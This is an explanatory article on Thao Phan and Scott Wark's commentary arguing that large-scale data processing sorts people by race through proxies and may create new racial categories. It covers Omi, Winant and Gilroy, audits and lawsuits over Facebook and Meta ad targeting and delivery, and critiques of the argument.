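# Thao Phan and Scott Wark's "Racial formations as data formations" (2021)

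## The commentary and the theories of race behind it

*Racial formations as data formations* (2021) is a five-page commentary by Thao Phan and Scott Wark on what large-scale data processing does to race. Phan and Wark argue that a computer system can sort people by race even when nobody has recorded their race. Other facts about a person that correlate with race, such as taste, interests or location, can serve as proxies for it. Phan and Wark also argue that this sorting produces new racial categories, which they call data formations, in addition to repeating the ones a society already has.

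The journal *Big Data & Society* published the commentary online on 30 September 2021, in a special theme on data, power and racial formation. Renee Shelby and Kathryn Henne introduced the theme in *Situating Questions of Data, Power and Racial Formation* (2022). They start from the observation that data can transform racial hierarchies as well as reinforce them, and the contributors examine this in relation to class, colonial history, disability, gender and sexuality. Shelby and Henne also have a practical interest in how anti-racist movements might use data.

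Phan is a feminist scholar of science and technology who lectures in sociology at the Australian National University. In *Science & technology studies scholar Dr Thao Phan wins 2025 Max Crawford Medal*, the Australian Academy of the Humanities credits Phan with research on how platforms classify their users, as Facebook does when it infers race from behaviour without asking. Wark is a media theorist who worked on People Like You, a British research project on personalisation. This account of their argument is based on the commentary's abstract and reference list, their summary for the journal's blog, their other papers, and quotations from the commentary in later work.

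### Racialisation and racial formation

Racialisation is the process by which a society comes to treat people as members of a race. In *Racial Formation in the United States* (first published in 1986), the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant defined it more precisely as extending racial meaning to a relationship, practice or group that had none before.

In *The Cambridge Handbook of Sociology*, Eileen O'Brien describes Omi and Winant's book as a break with three theories that reduced race to something else. Some sociologists had reduced it to ethnicity, so that racial conflict depended on how far a group assimilated. Others had reduced it to class, as a device capitalists use to divide workers, or to the after-effects of colonial rule. Omi and Winant held that race organises social life in its own right. They also rejected the usual views that race is either a fixed essence or an illusion.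 In their view, race has no fixed content but is real because governments and other institutions act on it.

They use the term "racial formation" for the making and remaking of race. *Formation, Racial*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, quotes the 1994 edition, which defines it as the "sociohistorical process by which racial categories are created, inhabited, transformed, and destroyed". The third edition, as quoted on the reference site Global Social Theory, replaces "categories" with "identities" and "inhabited" with "lived out". The older wording probably suits Phan and Wark better, because a category can exist in a database without anybody living it out as an identity.

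Racial formation happens through what Omi and Winant call racial projects. In *New Racial Preferences*, Carbado and Harris describe a racial project as, roughly, "how race is represented, deployed and institutionalized". A project links a picture of a racial group to an arrangement of laws, institutions or resources. In one of O'Brien's examples, opponents of affirmative action in the 1980s recast African Americans as people who wanted an unfair advantage over fair-minded whites. The phrase "reverse discrimination" conveyed this picture, which opponents used in the fight over policy.

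The category "Asian American" shows how a grouping can form without any one party controlling it, and then change what happens to the people in it. Before the 1960s, Chinese, Japanese and Korean Americans had no common political label, though the census, courts, legislature and schools treated them much alike. In the 1960s, activists adopted the name "Asian American" so that these groups could organise together. Outsiders also treated them as one group. In 1982, two men angry about car-industry jobs lost to Japanese competition killed Vincent Chin, who was Chinese American. His killing spurred an Asian American civil rights movement across the older ethnic lines, and according to O'Brien, the census had a matching racial category by 1990.

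Most of Omi and Winant's evidence concerns contests between the state and social movements. The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva objected in 1997 that they concentrate on explicitly political actors and neglect the ordinary people who keep racial ideas going in everyday talk. The objection matters when applying the theory to data, because an advertising platform is neither a state nor a social movement. In a 2000 restatement, however, Winant allowed for racial projects at every level "from the individual to the organizational". Phan and Wark can therefore extend the theory to data, though Omi and Winant give little detail in the original on how a commercial sorting system would fit into it.

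### Gilroy's argument for giving up race

Paul Gilroy, the British scholar whose work frames the commentary, goes further, arguing that because race is unstable, people should renounce it. He developed this position in a 1995 paper and the 1998 article "Race Ends Here", then set it out at full length in a 2000 book, published as *Against Race* in the United States and *Between Camps* in Britain.

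The argument begins with Gilroy's claim in *Between Camps* that people had to learn to see race: "There is no raw, untrained perception dwelling in the body." They learned much of this from the racial science of the eighteenth century, whose textbooks were full of pictures of skulls and of "Caucasian" heads. Racial scientists picked out certain physical traits, such as lips, jaws, hair texture and eye colour, and their choice of traits generated the races that they then claimed to have found. Gilroy adds that believers in race have never been able to say how many races there are.

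If race depends on trained ways of looking, it also depends on the scale at which people look, and Gilroy sorts the history of racial thinking by that scale. The early racial scientists worked at the scale of comparative anatomy, dissecting and measuring bodies and at one time filling skulls with lead shot. Later the skin became decisive. Observers looked no further than the surface of the body and read a person's race from its colour. Gilroy calls this *epidermalisation*, a term he takes from Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer. In the late twentieth century attention moved inward again, to cells and molecules, and Gilroy calls the politics of that scale "nano-politics".

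Gilroy had described the move from skin to cells earlier, in *The status of difference* (1995), where he was mostly pessimistic about it. His examples were people who had carried ideas of race over to the smaller scale. "Melanists" taught that the pigment melanin makes black people superior and works in the body like an antenna. The critic Elizabeth Alexander wrote of ancestral memories of terror carried in black flesh. Gilroy thought both asserted racial unity while passing over the divisions of class, gender and wealth among black people. He suggested that small differences between the cells of people who look alike might make the old racial typologies redundant, but warned that "deconstructing 'races' is not the same thing as doing away with racisms".

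Five years later, Gilroy was more hopeful, partly because of medical imaging. Ultrasound, magnetic resonance, positron emission tomography and computerised tomography had made the inside of the living body visible, and he thought attention was moving steadily "downward and inward". As Phan and Wark summarise his claim, all bodies are the same at the scales an MRI scan reaches. Genetics seemed to him to support the same view. As many as six pairs of genes might affect skin colour, with no single pair controlling it, and he could not readily match racial difference to complex genetic variation. He expected race to lose its relevance to medicine and then gradually disappear, and he saw an opportunity to help this along and build a humanism without race.

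That last step needs more than evidence from imaging, because a difference that is invisible on a scan can still decide who gets a job. Gilroy knows this, and the other half of his case is ethical. Race-thinking was used to justify slavery, colonial rule and genocide, and he argues that it also damages the people it treats as superior. *Can Race be Eradicated?*, a study of the postracial debate, points out that most people who doubt that race is real do not demand that everyone drop the category. Gilroy does both, but the facts about scanners and genes support his doubt that race is real much better than his demand that everyone abandon the category.

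One of Gilroy's own cases complicates even his doubt about race at the molecular scale. Henrietta Lacks, an African American woman from Baltimore, died of cervical cancer in 1951. Cells that a doctor had taken without her consent became the first human tumour cell line to grow in culture, and laboratories around the world have used them since. Enzymes in the cells later suggested that the donor was black, which perplexed researchers who had assumed she was white or had not thought about her race. Gilroy treats these as "race-defying" cells, but the episode can equally well be read the other way, because an enzyme led researchers working at the scale of molecules back to race.

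### An objection and Gilroy's reply

Many of Gilroy's critics worried less about the science than about who would be harmed by giving up the category of race. Shabbir Akhtar, a former community relations officer in Bradford, reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in *Nice idea, shame about nano-politics* (2000). He argued that anti-racist policy needs the category and that minorities need all the help they can get. In his view, Gilroy, then a Yale professor, would lose nothing if the policies ended, but an unemployed young person in the inner city might lose the one publicly funded project that offered any hope.

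Gilroy's answer is clearest in an interview with openDemocracy, *Neither Jews nor Germans*. One of the interviewers, Bola Gibson, raised a related worry that without race, minorities would dissolve into the majority culture. Gilroy replied that this reverses cause and effect, because racism produces races. He gave the example of unemployed Bengali teenagers in Brick Lane and Volvo-driving Indians in north-west London, who may differ in language and religion, and do differ in work and in when they came to Britain. "It is only racism that puts them into the same category: Asians," he said. He granted that changing concepts does not end racism, but he thought that dropping the language of race would improve anti-racist work.

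This is a good reply to Gibson. It seems weaker against Akhtar, because whoever runs a fund for minority projects still has to decide who qualifies, and "people whom racists treat as Asian" reintroduces the category. The history of "Asian American" raises the same problem. Institutions lumped those groups together, and their members then used the label to defend themselves. Gilroy concedes in *Between Camps* that oppressed groups have built solidarity out of categories forced on them and will not easily give it up.

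Another criticism concerns Gilroy's claim about scale. In *Reontologising race* (2006), the geographer Arun Saldanha found it strange that Gilroy expected genetics to dissolve race just because it works beneath the skin. Saldanha sided with Donna Haraway, a theorist of science, who held that the Human Genome Project turns race into information and so hardens it. Events gave this view some support. In a Boston Review essay on Gilroy's later book *Postcolonial Melancholia*, the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts pointed to BiDil, a heart-failure drug that American regulators approved in June 2005 specifically for African Americans. Roberts, who shares Gilroy's hostility to the idea of biological race, took the drug as one of several signs that the idea was coming back. The forecast that race would wither away was therefore in doubt well before Phan and Wark took up the argument.

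### What Phan and Wark take from each

Phan and Wark call Gilroy's forecast a provocation and use it "without necessarily endorsing" it, since they note that old forms of racism tend to persist. Their argument relies instead on its premise, that race is an effect of the techniques people use to represent it. If that is right, a new technique such as large-scale data processing can change what race is.

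Phan and Wark also describe it as post-visual, meaning that it works mostly through data processes that people cannot see and need not consider how a body looks. They do not suggest that the visual has gone away. Facial recognition still analyses faces, and other scholars had already used Gilroy to study such technology. *Digital Epidermalization* (Browne, 2010) applied Gilroy's account of "epidermal thinking" to identity documents and biometric technology, including the case of a Canadian citizen whom officials removed to India in 2003. Browne studies technology that assesses a body directly, while Phan and Wark are interested in systems that may never do so and that handle a person as a shifting cluster of data.

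Phan and Wark differ here from Gilroy, who hoped that race would lose its power once it was no longer visible. In their account, race continues to form out of sight, as an *epiphenomenon*, or by-product, of classifying and sorting. Saldanha's complaint that genetics turns race into information is similar, although it concerns genomes rather than algorithms.

Phan and Wark draw less on Omi and Winant than on Gilroy, the only theorist they name in the abstract. In the blog summary, they credit Omi and Winant with the "hugely-influential term" racial formation, which they adapt for their title. They also take from Omi and Winant the idea that racial categories are always open to remaking. They don't discuss racial projects or the contest between the state and social movements in either the abstract or the summary.

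That contest is hard to transfer to data formations in any case, because people whom a system has sorted into one may not know that it exists. The activists who took up "Asian American" knew about the category and could fight over its meaning. Phan and Wark accept that this difference changes how anyone could contest a data formation.

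## How a system can sort people by race without recording race

In their abstract, Phan and Wark describe modes of classification that "operate through proxies and abstractions". A proxy is a variable that correlates with another, such as race, and can stand in for it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article about programmers who leave race out of their data, gives zip code, income and previous arrests as American examples. Someone who knows enough of these facts about a person can often guess their race, so a platform can sort its users by race without anyone at the company intending to.

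### From behaviour to a racial grouping

The system starts by recording what people do. Speicher, Ali and colleagues found in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (2018) that Facebook tracked more than 1,100 yes-or-no attributes for each American user. Facebook also tracked interest in hundreds of thousands of things, from pizza to space exploration. It said the data could come from activity on its pages and apps, check-ins, and visits to outside websites that carry its advertising technology.

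The platform then groups similar users together. It has rather little data on any one person, so it fills the gaps by comparing that person with others who behave similarly. If people with many of the same interests clicked on an ad, the system predicts that this person will click too. This is *inductive classification*, sorting by patterns that a system finds in data, without categories fixed in advance. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, contrasts machine learning, which finds correlations in a large set of examples, with the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, for which specialists had to supply the knowledge.

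Some of the resulting groups will correlate with race, because language, neighbourhood and taste often do. An advertiser can then choose to show an ad to such a group or exclude the group from seeing it.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, of whom 200 belong to a racial group, A. It has no record of anyone's race. Four of its pages have 50 fans each, no user is a fan of more than one of them, and 49 of every 50 fans are in A. A landlord who wants no tenants from A tells the platform to hide an ad from the fans of all four pages.

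| | Cannot see the ad | Can see the ad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In group A | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 796 | 800 |

The landlord has excluded 98% of A and 0.5% of everyone else, and the only instruction was about four pages.

Now suppose the platform had once recorded race and then deleted the field. A user picked at random has a 20% chance of being in A. For a fan of one of the four pages the chance is 98%, and for a user who follows none of them it is 0.5%. Deleting the race field leaves this information in the lists of fans. The platform could also delete the four pages from its data, but a real platform records many thousands of other interests, and several weak proxies together can predict race as accurately as one strong proxy. Many proxies also have legitimate uses. In their companion article, Phan and Wark cite a 2016 law review article by Solon Barocas and Andrew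 Selbst, who point out that a proxy may be relevant to a sensible decision and still produce worse results for a protected group.

### Facebook's ethnic affinity categories

That companion article, Phan and Wark's *What personalisation can do for you!* (2021), appeared in the journal *Culture Machine* and uses Facebook as its main case. Between 2016 and 2020, Facebook let advertisers in the United States choose audiences by three categories of "ethnic affinity": African American, US Hispanic and Asian American. Facebook assigned users to these categories based on how they used the platform, whom they interacted with and what they liked.

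Facebook insisted that the categories were not racial. In a tutorial for advertisers, it described them as "based on affinity, not ethnicity". A spokesperson told the magazine Ars Technica that the African American label meant only that users "like African-American content", and that Facebook had no way for people to identify themselves by race. Phan and Wark accept that the distinction was reasonable in principle, since a white user with the right interests could presumably end up in the African American category. But they argue that in practice the categories functioned almost the same way as racial ones, and that the language of affinity let Facebook sort people by race while avoiding responsibility for it.

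The case only partly fits the idea of inductive classification. Facebook found signs of affinity in behaviour, but it chose the names of the three groups beforehand, and they look much like census categories. Facebook also never made clear which preferences put a person in the Asian American group.

In 2016 two journalists at ProPublica, Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr., tested what an advertiser could do with the labels. They bought a housing ad aimed at Facebook users looking for a home, and excluded anyone with an African American, US Hispanic or Asian American affinity. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids racial discrimination in housing ads. Facebook condemned such targeting as a misuse of its platform and, a few weeks later, said it would disable the categories for housing, employment and credit ads. By February 2017 it had announced that it would use software to detect such ads and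 require advertisers to certify their compliance. It also renamed the categories "multicultural affinity".

ProPublica tried again in November 2017 and could still place a housing ad with discriminatory targeting. Its journalists could also exclude particular neighbourhoods, an online version of redlining, the practice of denying services to residents of minority areas. Lawsuits followed, and Facebook removed a further 5,000 targeting options in August 2018. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, it agreed to stop letting advertisers target housing, employment and credit ads by age, gender or postcode.

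Phan and Wark also examine a campaign that Facebook presented as a success. Universal Pictures used the categories to market *Straight Outta Compton*, a 2015 film about the hip-hop group N.W.A. Doug Neil, a marketing executive at Universal, said that the studio had made one trailer for African Americans and another for a "general population" that excluded African Americans and Hispanics. The general trailer sold the film as the rise of Ice Cube and Dr. Dre. That audience knew Ice Cube as an actor and Dr. Dre as the face of a headphone brand. The trailer for African Americans opened with N.W.A.'s name.

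Phan and Wark think the contrast between the trailers reflects more than the audiences' different familiarity with the music. In the trailer they identify with the general audience, the slogan is "The World's Most Dangerous Group", and the images are of guns and clashes with police. In the other, Compton is "the most dangerous place in America" and the musicians respond to police brutality, including the beating of Rodney King. The danger has moved from the musicians to the society around them. This reading of the slogans is persuasive, but it is less secure as a comparison of what each audience saw on Facebook, because Phan and Wark watched the film's global trailer and its "red band" trailer on YouTube. A red band trailer is for adult audiences, which could by itself explain the swearing.

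On 11 August 2020 Facebook announced that it was removing the multicultural affinity categories, and presented this as clearing out options that few advertisers used. It encouraged advertisers to choose audiences by "language or culture" instead. Phan and Wark object that language can also be a proxy for race, so removing the categories made discrimination less convenient but still possible.

### Testing the proxies

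Speicher and colleagues had already tested this objection in 2018, while the categories still existed. They argued that an ad should be judged by the audience it selects, whatever attributes the advertiser used. Their representation ratio divides the share of a group that an ad targets by the share of everyone else that it targets. They called the larger of this ratio and its inverse the disparity. They suggested a disparity of 1.25 as a reasonable threshold for discrimination, which matches the "80% rule" from American employment practice.

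In the invented example, the landlord's ad can reach 2% of A and 99.5% of everyone else, a disparity of about 50. If the landlord excluded the fans of only one page, the ad could reach 75.5% of A and 99.9% of everyone else, a disparity of 1.32, which is still over the threshold.

Speicher and colleagues searched for proxies for race on Facebook using North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They uploaded voters of one race at a time and checked which of Facebook's attributes were most common among them. Black users were 7.06 times as likely as others to have the African American affinity label and 6.44 times as likely to have the label "very liberal", so banning the affinity label would have left advertisers with a substitute almost as strong. For Asian users, the best proxies were liberal politics (2.76), frequent travel (2.70) and an interest in vegetarianism (2.23).

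They then looked at the interests that users share with the audiences of particular publications. Starting from about 3,000 news outlets, they followed Facebook's suggestions of related interests until they had nearly 240,000 interests. Of the people interested in the news page Nuestro Diario, 98% had the "Hispanic affinity" label, compared with 16% of American Facebook users. For the magazine Hoa hoc Tro, 95% had the Asian American label, compared with 3.4% of users overall.

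Phan and Wark cite the Nuestro Diario figure as an example of how proxies work. The 98% is the share of the page's audience that Facebook had labelled Hispanic based on their behaviour, not the share who identify as Hispanic. It also doesn't measure how many Hispanic users an advertiser could reach through the page. In the invented example, each page's audience was 98% A but included fewer than a quarter of A's members. A landlord who excluded only the readers of Nuestro Diario would probably leave most Hispanic users in the ad's audience.

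The label seems to have been a good substitute for race for Black users, a middling one for Hispanic users and a poor one for Asian users. When Speicher and colleagues uploaded records of 10,000 voters listed as Black, 82.5% of those Facebook could reach had the matching label. The figure was 50.8% for Hispanic voters and 28.8% for Asian voters. Some of the gap may come from Facebook linking voters to the wrong accounts.

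The study's clearest case of inductive classification involved "lookalike audiences". An advertiser gives Facebook a list of customers, and Facebook finds other people who resemble them. Speicher and colleagues supplied lists of 10,000 voters of a single race, with names, locations and phone numbers but no racial field. For each list, Facebook returned about 21 million similar Americans, in five bands of decreasing similarity. The African American affinity label was 5.52 times as common among the Black voters on the original list as in the country as a whole, and 5.24 times as common in the closest band. Across the lists for all four racial groups, only one band fell below the 1.25 threshold. Without being told to look for race, the system selected people by whatever distinguished those on the list, and much of that correlated with race.

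### What the platform does after the advertiser has chosen

In these tests, the advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform then chooses which of those people see the ad. The ad can therefore reach a skewed audience even if the advertiser chose a balanced one.

Facebook runs an auction each time it has an ad space to fill. In the version that Imana, Shen and colleagues describe in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the ad with the highest total value wins. Total value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for quality. If the system predicts that fans of hip-hop will respond to an ad three times as often as other users, the first part of the ad's total value is three times as high for them at the same bid. The ad will win more auctions for those users, and if they are disproportionately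 Black, its audience will be too.

In an early audit of Google by race, *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 names associated with black or white people. On the website with more advertising, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting that the person had an arrest record. The company behind the ads said it had given Google the same text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If so, the difference may have come from Google's technology picking up bias in society.

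In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues separated the effects of ad delivery from those of targeting on Facebook by running ads with identical target audiences and budgets at the same time. Facebook reports the region of the people who see an ad but not their race, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences of white people from some parts of North Carolina and Black people from others. They then inferred viewers' race from their region. The audience reached by an ad for country music albums was 80% white, compared with 45% for a general list of albums and 13% for hip-hop albums.

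Job and housing ads also reached racially skewed audiences. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 70% white, and ads for janitor jobs reached one that was over 75% Black. Some housing ads reached audiences that were over 72% Black, while others reached audiences that were only 51% Black. The housing result is more reliable because Ali and colleagues ran each housing ad twice, swapping the regions from which they took Black and white voters. They ran the job ads on a single audience in which race and region coincided, so a regional difference in demand for some jobs could look like a racial one. They also cautioned that they could not infer from their own ads how housing or job ads are delivered in general.

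Another of their experiments, on gender, helps to explain how any such skew arises. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square, and used them in ads aimed at all American users. Men made up about 60% of the audience for the masculine images and about 45% for the feminine ones. Users could not have been reacting to images they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had evidently classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

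### Settlements and lawsuits

The 2019 settlement covered how Facebook let advertisers target ads, but not how it delivered them. The same year, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook, which replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. In 2022 Facebook, by then renamed Meta, settled a case over delivery with the Department of Justice and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

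The system compares two racial breakdowns for each housing ad. The first is each racial group's share of all recent ad views among people eligible to see the ad. The second is each group's share of that ad's views. Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If two groups each account for half of the eligible views, but the ad's views split 40% to 60%, the variance is 10%. When variance is high, Meta's software adjusts the advertiser's bids to shift delivery. Among ads with at least 1,000 views, 81% must have a racial variance of 10% or less.

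Meta still does not ask users their race, so it estimates race from surname and zip code. The remedy therefore depends on proxies for race, just as the discrimination did.

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running identical ads with and without it. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 ads without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. This slightly overstates the improvement, because they had to estimate the baseline from the average delivery of the ads that had the system on. The raw shares are stronger evidence. An ad for a hair product had an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

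Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, but it had much less effect there. When Imana and colleagues declared the same hair product ad as an employment or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black. Across their main experiments, the system also reduced the number of people an ad reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching them by about 12%. Another weakness of the settlement is that it counts views, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have no gender variance.

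The settlement did not cover education. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reported racial discrimination in how Meta delivered ads for real schools. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, alleged in its *Complaint*, filed in the District of Columbia in February 2025, that Meta disproportionately steers ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, whose author used to work for the group leading the case, links the claim to that audit, which found the same pattern even when advertisers chose neutral audiences.

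On 24 July 2025, the court entirely rejected Meta's request to dismiss the case, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, by the Washington Lawyers' Committee, which represents the Equal Rights Center. The ruling lets the claims under local human rights and consumer protection law go forward, but it does not establish that Meta discriminated. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, as ongoing.

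## The claim that data sorting creates new racial categories

The lawsuits against Facebook and Meta concern groups that everyone already recognises, such as Black and white users. Phan and Wark make the more ambitious claim that sorting people by data can produce racial groupings that did not exist before. In the blog summary of their commentary, they praise existing research on how computer systems reproduce historical inequalities by using biased data. But they think it misses part of the problem, because "algorithmic techniques transform the inputs they work on".

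Suppose a bank trains a lending system on decades of decisions by managers who turned away Black applicants. The system will probably learn to turn away similar applicants. Critics often call this "garbage in, garbage out", and in principle the bank could reduce the problem by using better records. Phan and Wark's concern would remain even then, because the system would still sort applicants into groups, some of which might be new.

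One can also look beyond biased data without accepting that the categories are new. In *The algorithmic other*, Love (2026) wants to get past talk of bias and fairness, but describes algorithmic governance as "translating historically constituted social hierarchies" into computational form. For Love, the technology changes how an old hierarchy operates. Phan and Wark need the stronger claim that data sorting creates new racial categories.

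### The steps of the argument

The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Race is an effect of the techniques that people use to represent it.
2. Large-scale data processing represents people as shifting clusters of data, and not as single, coherent subjects.
3. Some of these clusters are new groupings, and the people in them cannot see them.
4. Large-scale data processing therefore changes the category of race itself.

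The conclusion doesn't follow from the other three statements. A platform might group people who have recently moved house and bought a dog. That cluster could be new and hidden without changing anything about race. The conclusion also requires that some of the new clusters be racial, and most of the difficulty lies in showing that they are.

Phan and Wark call the processing *post-visual* because its effects, as well as its workings, are hard to see. If a platform doesn't show someone an ad for a flat, they see a different ad and have no reason to suspect anything, whereas a would-be tenant turned away at the door by a landlord at least knows that something happened.

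Phan and Wark call racial groupings an *epiphenomenon* because they appear as a by-product when a company tries to predict clicks. Philosophers of mind use the word more strictly, for a by-product with no effects of its own. Data formations would be harmless in that sense, because the sorting would cause all the damage. Phan and Wark presumably use the word more loosely, since they also think data formations change the terms on which people can contest race.

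### Does race depend on techniques of classification?

Gilroy's examples of techniques that shaped race come mostly from science and medicine, but American citizenship law also shaped it. In 1920 an Oregon court ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who had served in the American military, could become a citizen. Federal law at the time let only white people and people of African birth or descent naturalise. The government appealed, and the appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Amritsar, was a white person. In 1923 the Supreme Court ruled that he was not, reasoning that anyone could tell Indians from whites by their physical characteristics.

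The legal scholar Fanna Gamal opens *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* with this case. In its question, the appeals court treated caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace as evidence of race, and the Supreme Court presented its answer as common knowledge. Gamal concludes that calling such facts "proxies" for race is misleading because it implies that race existed separately from them. Courts and officials had used those facts to decide who belonged to which race.

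Thind's case is good evidence that methods of classification help decide where one race ends and another begins, but it doesn't show that race is only an effect of those methods. The ruling mattered because a government enforced it. Thind would not have lost his citizenship if a scholar had classified him the same way in a journal article.

Phan and Wark probably need only the modest version of their premise, that race depends partly on how people classify one another. If that is true, a new way of classifying people can change race. Whether data processing has done so depends on what banks, landlords, police forces and governments do with the clusters.

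The secrecy of the clusters is no evidence that they are new, since a copy of the census categories could be hidden just as well. The secrecy is also incomplete, as journalists at ProPublica found Facebook's ethnic affinity labels in a menu that any advertiser could open. It does make data formations harder to challenge. In their companion article, Phan and Wark add that the platforms' own staff may not fully understand the groupings, because machine learning builds them from huge amounts of user data. They describe this with the sociologist Adrian Mackenzie's phrase, a "margin of indeterminacy" inside the platforms.

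### When a cluster matches an existing race

If a cluster has the same members as an existing race, it is hard to say what is new about it. In the invented example of the landlord, the fans of four pages differed from group A by only eight people, the four outsiders who were fans and the four members of A who were not. The method was new, but the 196 members of A whom the landlord excluded would also have been excluded if the landlord had asked about their race.

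Phan and Wark reply in the companion article that Facebook's categories "aren't simple reifications of prior racial categories". They argue that older forms of racism start from an existing community, whereas Facebook assembles groups from what individuals like and click on. Facebook could therefore include one member of a family in a category and exclude another.

In Speicher and colleagues' test, Facebook's Asian American label missed most of the voters listed as Asian. This could be evidence of a new grouping under an old name, or simply that Facebook was bad at guessing who was Asian American.

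The choice between these readings depends on the first step of the argument. If race is only an effect of techniques of representation, there is no correct list of Asian Americans for Facebook to get wrong, and its list is just another version of the category. But people can be wrong about social categories too. An advertiser who chose the label to reach Asian Americans, and missed most of them, would have had reason to complain. The case for treating the label as a separate category would be stronger if other institutions had adopted it, or if people had begun to treat those given the label as a distinct group. Phan and Wark give no example of either, and Facebook withdrew the label in 2020.

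### When it does not match

A cluster that cuts across existing races is more clearly new, but then there must be some other reason to call it racial. Suppose the same platform, with 200 users in A and 800 others, shares its data with a lender. The lender's system finds that people who change address often, use prepaid phones and browse late at night tend to miss payments. It refuses loans to all 100 users who fit this pattern, 40 in A and 60 outside it.

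The lender has refused 20% of A and 7.5% of everyone else, so members of A are about 2.7 times as likely to be refused. A researcher who compares refusal rates by race will find this disparity, but won't see that 60 people outside A now share the same disadvantage, or that the 100 form a group. Phan and Wark's idea is useful here because it draws attention to the cluster, though it takes a further argument to show that the cluster is racial.

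In the companion article, Phan and Wark take such an argument from the media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun. In a 2013 essay, Chun proposed thinking of "race and/as technology". She sets aside the dispute over whether race is biological or cultural and focuses on what people use it to do, its "utility regardless of its essence". On this view, a grouping that landlords use to keep some people out of a neighbourhood functions as race, whatever the platform calls it and whatever its members look like.

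Chun's approach is effective against Facebook's defence that affinity is different from ethnicity, but it gives less support to the claim that data sorting creates new racial categories. Phan and Wark themselves say that advertisers could use the affinity categories for almost the same purposes as racial ones, and a tool used for the same purposes on much the same people sounds like a new version of an old tool. They also say that race, once a platform has processed it, sits "alongside its prior manifestations". This suggests that data processing adds a way of practising race to the existing ones, which is a more moderate conclusion than that it transforms the category itself.

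A test based on function would also count too many categories as racial. Car insurers group drivers by age and charge young drivers far more, but that doesn't make young drivers a race.

Gamal offers a narrower test in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, defining racialisation as ranking people by giving them a group status based on attributes that others regard as inherent and unchangeable. Classing drivers as young does not meet this test, because they get older. Gamal thinks that the groupings Meta builds for advertisers do meet it, and cites Phan and Wark's companion article in support. Meta can use these groupings to give people different access to housing, jobs and credit, and Gamal argues that it should not have this power.

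But many of Meta's groupings also seem to fail Gamal's test of inherent and permanent difference. Examples in the article include parents with toddlers and people interested in cooking, and advertisers know that nobody stays in the first group permanently. Gamal says the system assumes that certain traits make a group's members meaningfully different from other people, but this is a much weaker condition, which almost any classification would satisfy. The problem is worse for Phan and Wark because they emphasise that the clusters shift.

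### Race by association

Phan and Wark give a better answer in a later chapter, "Race, by Proxy" (2024), written for *Global Governance by Data* (edited by Fleur Johns, Gavin Sullivan and Dimitri Van Den Meerssche, Cambridge University Press, scheduled for July 2026). In the abstract, they accept that racism continues in many familiar forms, but argue that algorithmic systems also enact race through "latent associations between features of data", without anyone reading it from a person's appearance or genes.

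On this account, the lender's group of 100 is racial because of its association with A. Members of A may move house more often because landlords have treated them badly, and use prepaid phones because phone companies have refused them contracts. The pattern reflects that history, and the lender's system then applies it to 60 other people. This explains why the group has something to do with race even though most of its members are outside A, and why a group of people who like cake normally doesn't.

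The reply has two weaknesses. First, as Gamal points out, almost everything correlates with race to some degree in a society as divided as the United States. Somebody therefore has to decide how strong a correlation must be to make a cluster racial, and they can't decide that from statistics alone. Second, a proxy has to stand in for something. If a cluster is racial only because it correlates with an existing race, then data formations depend on the older categories, and the claim that they are new is harder to defend.

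Thind's case helps with the second weakness. If officials put together the older races from facts such as birthplace, religion and ancestry, then a race can start out as a bundle of correlated facts and become a category in its own right. A data formation could do the same. If insurers, employers and landlords all adopted the lender's pattern, the 60 people outside A would meet the same refusals as the 40 inside it. Those refusals would force them to move more often, so the pattern would fit them even better. If other people then began to see the 100 as a certain kind of person, racial meaning would have spread to a group that had none before, which is what Omi and Winant mean by racialisation.

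This would be a new racial category in the full sense, but it requires much more than a cluster in a database. The ruling against Thind was public and binding, and it applied to other Indian immigrants too, whereas an advertising cluster may last for a single campaign and affect nothing outside it.

### Predictive policing

Police forecasts come closer to meeting these conditions, because they can lead police to send officers to the same places repeatedly. Camille Crichlow, a doctoral researcher at University College London, applied Phan and Wark's idea to such forecasts in 2023. Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. PredPol, which grew out of the Los Angeles Police Department, uses the type of crime data that police already hold, along with location and time of day. HunchLab, a later system, also uses data on takeaway restaurants,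 schools, bus stops, bars, the weather and holidays, but race is not among the inputs listed for either system.

Part of the problem is the familiar one of biased data. Crichlow cites the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who describes how a forecast can be self-fulfilling. If the police have recorded many crimes in an area, the software marks it as high risk. More officers go there and detect more crimes, and the new records then seem to confirm the forecast.

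Crichlow thinks the software also creates zones of suspicion from correlations between many variables, and that anyone inside a zone becomes more suspect because of where they are. The zones tend to coincide with communities that already suffer racism, but they need not follow the physical signs of race. Crichlow considers this a data formation in Phan and Wark's sense, with racialisation as a by-product of the proxies.

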